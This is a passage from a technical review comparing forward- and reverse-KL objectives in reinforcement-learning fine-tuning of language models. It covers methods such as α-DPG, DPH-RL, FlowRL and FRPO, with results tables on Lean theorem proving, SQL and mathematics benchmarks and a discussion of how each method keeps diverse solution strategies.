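At α = 0.999, the ratio p\*/π is raised to the power 0.001, so every correct trace gets nearly the same reward. The update is then almost plain reward maximization, and A's lead keeps growing.

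Smaller values of α restore lost strategies, but the weights they produce vary widely. If each of the 300 tokens in a proof is 1% less likely under the policy than under the target, the target-to-policy ratio for the whole proof is about 20. Kruszewski and colleagues found training unstable at α of 0.5 or less without a cap on the pseudo-reward, which they set at 10. The cap weakens the forward KL where it should act most strongly. If B's probability had fallen to 0.001, the uncapped step at α = 0 would raise its logit by 0.20, and the capped step by only about 0.01. Either step would also require the policy to sample a B trace, which happens 0.4% of the time with four samples.

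### Proofs in Lean

Kruszewski and colleagues trained the same 7B theorem prover that He and colleagues used for the unlikeliness reward, and tested it on 200 held-out theorems with 256 attempts each. They measured the entropy of the tactics (commands that transform a proof goal) and premises (existing lemmas) in each model's attempts. Pass rates are percentages, and GRPO has no KL penalty unless the table gives a β.

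| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 | tactic entropy | premise entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base model | 55.3 | 86.5 | 2.81 | 4.14 |
| GRPO | 70.0 | 81.0 | 1.64 | 2.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 | 2.67 | 3.94 |
| unlikeliness reward | 67.7 | 86.0 | 2.13 | 3.23 |
| pass@k training | 55.9 | 87.5 | 2.84 | 4.27 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 | 2.64 | 3.90 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 | 2.65 | 3.87 |
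| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 | 2.34 | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.995 | 72.0 | 82.5 | 1.60 | 2.59 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 1.57 | 2.54 |

This is roughly the order the gradients predict. With α = 0.25, the model proved 15 more theorems than with GRPO, but its pass@1 was 8 points lower. Training with GRPO or α = 0.999 made many theorems of medium difficulty easy (proved in at least 80% of attempts), but many hard ones became unsolvable within 256 attempts. With α = 0.25, fewer theorems became easier and only three became unsolvable. In a separate check, the GRPO-trained model wrote the same proof 16 times for one theorem.

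However, GRPO with β = 0.1 did nearly as well as the forward KL (α = 0), although its penalty is a reverse KL. It proved two fewer theorems, with slightly higher entropy for both tactics and premises. Much of the gap between α-DPG and ordinary GRPO therefore seems to come from ordinary GRPO having no KL penalty. At β = 0.1, the tilted distribution is already very close to the filtered one on most of these theorems, so the two methods had almost the same target.

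At equal accuracy, α-DPG's advantage in coverage is small. With α = 0.9, it proved 172 theorems, the same number as the unlikeliness reward, and their pass@1 differs by less than a point. With α = 0.995, it proved three more theorems than GPG, a plain policy-gradient method that reached 71.8% pass@1, but luck could easily explain that difference.

Every method had the same training budget of 512 samples per step for 200 steps, but other settings differed. Pass@k training used half the learning rate of the others, and GRPO was run with only two values of β, while α-DPG was run with 13 values of α. With that many values, one α-DPG model is likely to score highest on a small test set by chance.

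The low pass@1 at small α is also hard to interpret, because the best policy under the forward KL would give only correct answers. The model may be unable to represent the filtered distribution, or 200 steps may have been too few to approach it. Kruszewski and colleagues did not test rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which would have been a useful comparison because it also fits the filtered distribution under the forward KL. Their experiments also cover only one task and one base model.

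### Rehearsing what the base model could do

DPH-RL, the method in *The Choice of Divergence*, uses the forward KL to preserve abilities the model already has. Before training, the base model answers every problem eight times. Problems it solves at least six times (seven for Qwen models) go into a "near-perfect" set, and the rest go into an exploration set. The model trains on the exploration set with ordinary reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty. For each near-perfect problem, the loss has no reward term, only a divergence from the base model computed on one stored correct answer.

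In the forward-KL version, DPH-F, the loss on a stored answer is −log π(y) plus a constant. This is supervised fine-tuning on the base model's correct answers, so on easy problems it approximates the filtered distribution with a single sample. The reversed penalty that GX-Chen and colleagues analyzed also trains on the base model's wrong answers, a fault that DPH-F avoids.

The main experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries on the BIRD dataset. Spider is a second query benchmark. The last column shows the average pass@k over six mathematics benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64. "Greedy" is the accuracy with greedy decoding. DPH-JS replaces the forward KL with the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a symmetric measure.

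| Training | BIRD, greedy | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, pass@16 | mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| reverse-KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-F | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

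On BIRD, the forward and reverse KL are nearly tied in greedy accuracy and pass@16, and neither recovers the base model's coverage. DPH-F's advantage appears on tasks outside the training data. Compared with no penalty, the reverse-KL penalty gave better coverage on BIRD, the same coverage on Spider, and worse coverage only on mathematics. Only the mathematics result fits the abstract's claim that the reverse KL "actively accelerates this decay".

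These comparisons change more than the direction of the KL, because DPH-RL also stops rewarding easy problems and replays stored answers, while the reverse-KL baseline does neither. Tests of intermediate divergences within DPH-RL are more informative. As the divergence moved toward the forward KL, pass@16 rose from 80.1% to 82.5%, 83.6% and 85.7% on Spider, and from 69.1% to 71.6% on BIRD.

The results for DPH-JS suggest another explanation, that replaying correct answers from the base model may matter more than an unlimited penalty for losing them. The JS divergence is bounded, so the penalty for abandoning a base-model answer stays small. Taking the formula for whole answers literally, if the policy has made a stored answer 100 times less likely, the JS gradient that raises its probability is only about 2% as strong as the forward KL's. DPH-JS nevertheless performed about as well as DPH-F.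 The weight of the divergence also matters, since raising it from 0.01 to 0.2 increased DPH-JS's pass@16 on BIRD from 68.1% to 72.4%.

More rehearsal preserved more coverage but eventually reduced accuracy. When the researchers applied both the reward and the divergence to all 8,958 training problems, pass@16 on BIRD reached 76.6%, above the base model's score, but greedy accuracy fell to 57.4%, below GRPO's. When they limited the near-perfect set to the 692 problems that the base model solved in all eight attempts, pass@16 was 73.5% and greedy accuracy was 61.4%. They recommend this stricter threshold and using all eight stored answers for each problem.

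Training on mathematics gave similar rankings. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average pass@k over seven benchmarks was 65.4% before training, 67.7% with GRPO, 68.0% with a reverse-KL penalty, 70.4% with DPH-F and 70.7% with DPH-JS. For Llama, the average fell from 55.1% to 51.8% with GRPO and to 49.6% with the reverse KL, but only to 54.4% with DPH-F. Unlike GRPO, DPH-RL needs extra computation for the eight preliminary attempts per problem, but it saves some by not running the base model during training.

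### Reaching beyond the base model

Both approaches depend on what the base model already does. A model that perfectly fit the filtered distribution would still use rare strategies rarely, whereas MARA and UCPO aim to make strategies equally common. If the base model never solves a problem, filtering leaves no solutions to train on. DPH-RL has a similar limit because it relies on problems that the base model solves almost every time, and harder datasets contain few of them.

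Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*, use the forward KL to let the policy move further from the base model. They argue that a reverse-KL penalty confines the policy to outputs the base model can produce, because the penalty is infinite anywhere else. Each term of a forward-KL penalty is weighted by the base model's probability, so outputs that the base model never produces add nothing to the penalty. They prove that, with an entropy bonus added, the optimal policy gives such outputs probability in proportion to exp(reward/β), where β is the weight of the bonus.

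The mathematics is right, but a language model gives every text some probability, so the reverse KL never rules out a solution completely. At common coefficients, the penalty is also too small to have much effect. The main obstacle is that training is unlikely ever to sample a correct trace, and changing the penalty can solve this only if it changes what the policy explores.

Deng and colleagues' full method, RAPO, also flattens the reference distribution where rewards are low, to encourage exploration. They trained Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 mathematics problems and report the following pass@1024 scores, shown here as percentages.

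| Training | 3B, AIME 2024 | 3B, AIME 2025 | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base model | 64.6 | 60.0 | 77.7 | 64.6 |
| GRPO, reverse KL | 65.6 | 64.6 | 74.4 | 65.7 |
| forward KL | 66.1 | 70.6 | 68.8 | 80.0 |
| RAPO | 63.0 | 65.3 | 80.9 | 71.4 |

Changing only the direction of the KL penalty helped the 7B model a lot on one benchmark and hurt it on the other. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, and lucky guesses can account for much of an AIME score at this k, so the table is weak evidence about reasoning. On the problems where the 7B base model scored zero, RAPO scored 35.0% and 47.9% on the two tests. GRPO with the reverse KL scored 25.0% and 16.6%, so its penalty did not prevent it from solving some of them. The forward-KL runs also had an entropy bonus that this baseline lacked.

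### Matching probability to reward

A reward can also define a distribution to sample from instead of a quantity to maximize. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, initially define a target in which a trace's probability is proportional to exp(b × reward), with b = 15. They then multiply it by the base model's probability, which turns it into the tilted distribution with a KL coefficient of 1/b. To fit it, they use the trajectory balance loss from generative flow networks:

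$$\mathcal{L}(y) = \big(\log Z + \log\pi(y) - \log\pi_0(y) - b\,r(y)\big)^2.$$

The loss is zero on every trace only when the policy exactly matches the target, π(y) = π₀(y)exp(b r(y))/Z. FlowRL trains a small neural network to predict log Z from the problem, because computing Z exactly would require an infeasible sum over all possible traces.

Differentiating the loss with respect to the policy's weights gives

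$$2\left(\log Z + \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - b\,r(y)\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y).$$

Averaged over the policy's own samples, this is twice the gradient of the reverse KL from the policy to the tilted distribution. The term with log Z disappears because ∇log π averages to zero. FlowRL therefore has the same target and divergence as reward maximization with a KL penalty. Like GRPO, it trains on recent samples from the policy.

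Zhu and colleagues say that FlowRL encourages mode coverage, and that they chose the reverse KL because they can sample only from the policy. *Beyond Mode Collapse* objects that a method minimizing a reverse KL remains prone to mode-seeking. The two papers are describing different parts of the method, since the target keeps every correct strategy but the reverse KL is slow to restore one that the policy has nearly lost. In the running example, at a pass rate of 0.99 and with a KL coefficient of 1/15, a step of size 1 would raise B's logit by 0.004 and A's by 0.001. B would recover, but about 40 times more slowly than under the forward KL.

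FlowRL's actual loss makes even this recovery doubtful. To prevent exploding gradients, it divides both log-probabilities by the trace's length but leaves the reward unchanged. For a 1,000-token trace, this gives the log-ratio the same weight relative to the reward as a KL coefficient of 1/15,000, far below the 0.001 common in GRPO. The loss therefore moves the policy only very weakly toward a diverse target, so FlowRL's improvements probably have other causes.

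Average accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks was higher with FlowRL than with GRPO, at 35.6% versus 32.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and 48.4% versus 38.3% for Qwen2.5-32B. But on AMC 2023, the 7B model scored ten points lower with FlowRL than with GRPO. Removing FlowRL's correction for slightly outdated samples reduced the 7B average from 35.6% to 26.7%, a larger difference than the one between FlowRL and GRPO.

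Zhu and colleagues measured diversity by having GPT-4o-mini rate the responses to AIME problems, and FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as the best baseline. None of their mathematics models exceeded 27% accuracy on these tests, so most of the rated responses were wrong. They also compared a trace from GRPO with one from FlowRL on a problem about boxes with surface area 54 and volume 23. The GRPO trace applied the same inequality three times and failed, while the FlowRL trace assumed two equal sides, obtained a cubic equation and solved it. The FlowRL solution is better, but a single trace can't show that FlowRL found more solutions.

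Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, found that FlowRL's learned estimate of log Z didn't help. Average accuracy was 35.6% with the estimate and 36.2% when they replaced it with random noise. This is consistent with the gradient formula, in which noise that doesn't depend on the sampled trace leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The learned estimate also made training unstable, and in FlowRL's logs the gradient norm exceeded a million in 55 of 421 steps.

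Liu and colleagues' method, GFlowRL, estimates log Z by averaging the value implied by each sample in a group, and limits the influence of extreme samples. The average serves as a baseline, like the group average in GRPO. On the same 7B benchmarks, GFlowRL scored 40.9%, or 37.0% without the limit on extreme samples. The scores for GRPO, PPO and FlowRL match those of Zhu and colleagues to the second decimal, so Liu and colleagues probably did not rerun these methods. Varying b from 1 to 15 changed accuracy by less than two points, which fits the calculation that the matching term has little effect.

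A language-model judge rated diversity at 1.2 out of 5 for GRPO, 2.6 for FlowRL and 3.9 for GFlowRL. Programming results are a more objective check. On LiveCodeBench, GFlowRL led GRPO by 5.9 points with one attempt and 5.7 with 16, while FlowRL's lead over GRPO fell from 4.7 to 4.0. If these methods kept many more rare solutions, their lead should have grown with the number of attempts. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters averaged 83.4% when trained with GFlowRL and 82.4% with GRPO, but these are also average accuracies, not measures of coverage.

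*Beyond Mode Collapse* proposes an alternative, DMPO, which adds a term to GRPO that matches the policy to a target distribution within each group of samples. Each sample's target share is proportional to its exponentiated reward, and its share under the policy is proportional to the exponential of its average log-probability per token. DMPO penalizes the squared difference between the two shares.

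The researchers present this as an approximation to the forward KL. They use squared error because the forward KL's gradient can grow without limit as the policy's share approaches zero, but that unlimited growth makes the forward KL mass-covering. Averaging log-probabilities over tokens also hides large differences. If two traces of 1,000 tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.2 and −0.5, the first is e^300 times as likely as the second, but DMPO assigns them shares of 57% and 43%.

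With a verifier, DMPO's target gives every correct sample in the group an equal share. If the group contains 14 A traces, one B trace and one failure, A's total share is 14 times B's, compared with 3.75 times in the filtered distribution. If no sample uses C, the term does not help preserve it. Like the unlikeliness reward, DMPO can raise the probability of rare traces relative to common ones, but it uses no information about the base model's strategies beyond GRPO's usual penalty.

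On NP-Bench, a set of hard optimization problems such as finding short routes, DMPO scored 43.9% for solution quality, against 40.1% for GRPO. It also gained 2.0% on mathematical reasoning. The optimization results suggest that DMPO explores usefully, but they are not evidence that it keeps several equally correct methods.

### When the reverse KL did better

The clearest contrary result comes from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*. Their starting point is a gap in GRPO's usual KL penalty, which is a separate loss on each token. Its gradient accounts for the token's own departure from the base model, but not for how that token changes everything written after it. The opening words that commit a trace to recursion may cost little themselves but lead to many unusual tokens later. Their method, FRPO, subtracts the remaining log-ratios from each token's advantage:

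$$\hat A_t = \hat A^{\text{GRPO}} - \beta\sum_{j\ge t}\log\frac{\pi(a_j\mid s_j)}{\pi_0(a_j\mid s_j)}.$$

They then tried both directions of the penalty on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The table gives pass@16, in percent, for matching estimators of the two divergences.

| Penalty | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| forward KL | 75.6 | 22.3 | 18.9 | 70.6 | 53.1 | 46.4 |
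| reverse KL | 84.8 | 32.2 | 11.8 | 79.2 | 58.6 | 48.0 |

The reverse KL scored higher on five of the six benchmarks. These are pass@16 scores, so the forward KL didn't simply trade accuracy for coverage. Yao and colleagues suggest that the forward KL keeps entropy higher than is useful for mathematics. This is plausible because their forward penalty protects everything the base model writes, including its mistakes. DPH-RL rehearses only correct answers, which may be why its forward KL helped.

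FRPO with the reverse KL also improved coverage in their largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. Average pass@16 over the six benchmarks was 55.6% before training, 64.6% with GRPO and no penalty, 61.8% with the usual penalty, and 72.6% with FRPO. Entropy was higher with FRPO than with the usual penalty. In the 4B model, the usual penalty did slightly better than FRPO (68.3% versus 66.6%). A mode-seeking penalty can therefore improve coverage, and how it enters the gradient can matter as much as its direction. The forward penalty of Deng and colleagues is also a separate loss, so it has the same gap.

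With the same coefficient, the best policy under a forward-KL penalty can be wrong far more often than the best one under a reverse-KL penalty, so the two penalties aren't equally strong. The reverse-KL baseline in the DPH-RL paper used a coefficient of 0.01, chosen from several because models trained with values above 0.02 learned less than those trained with DAPO, not because it gave the best coverage. A fair comparison would tune each penalty until both models reached the same pass@1, include the base-model samples drawn before training in the budget, and then compare the number of strategies in equal numbers of correct solutions.
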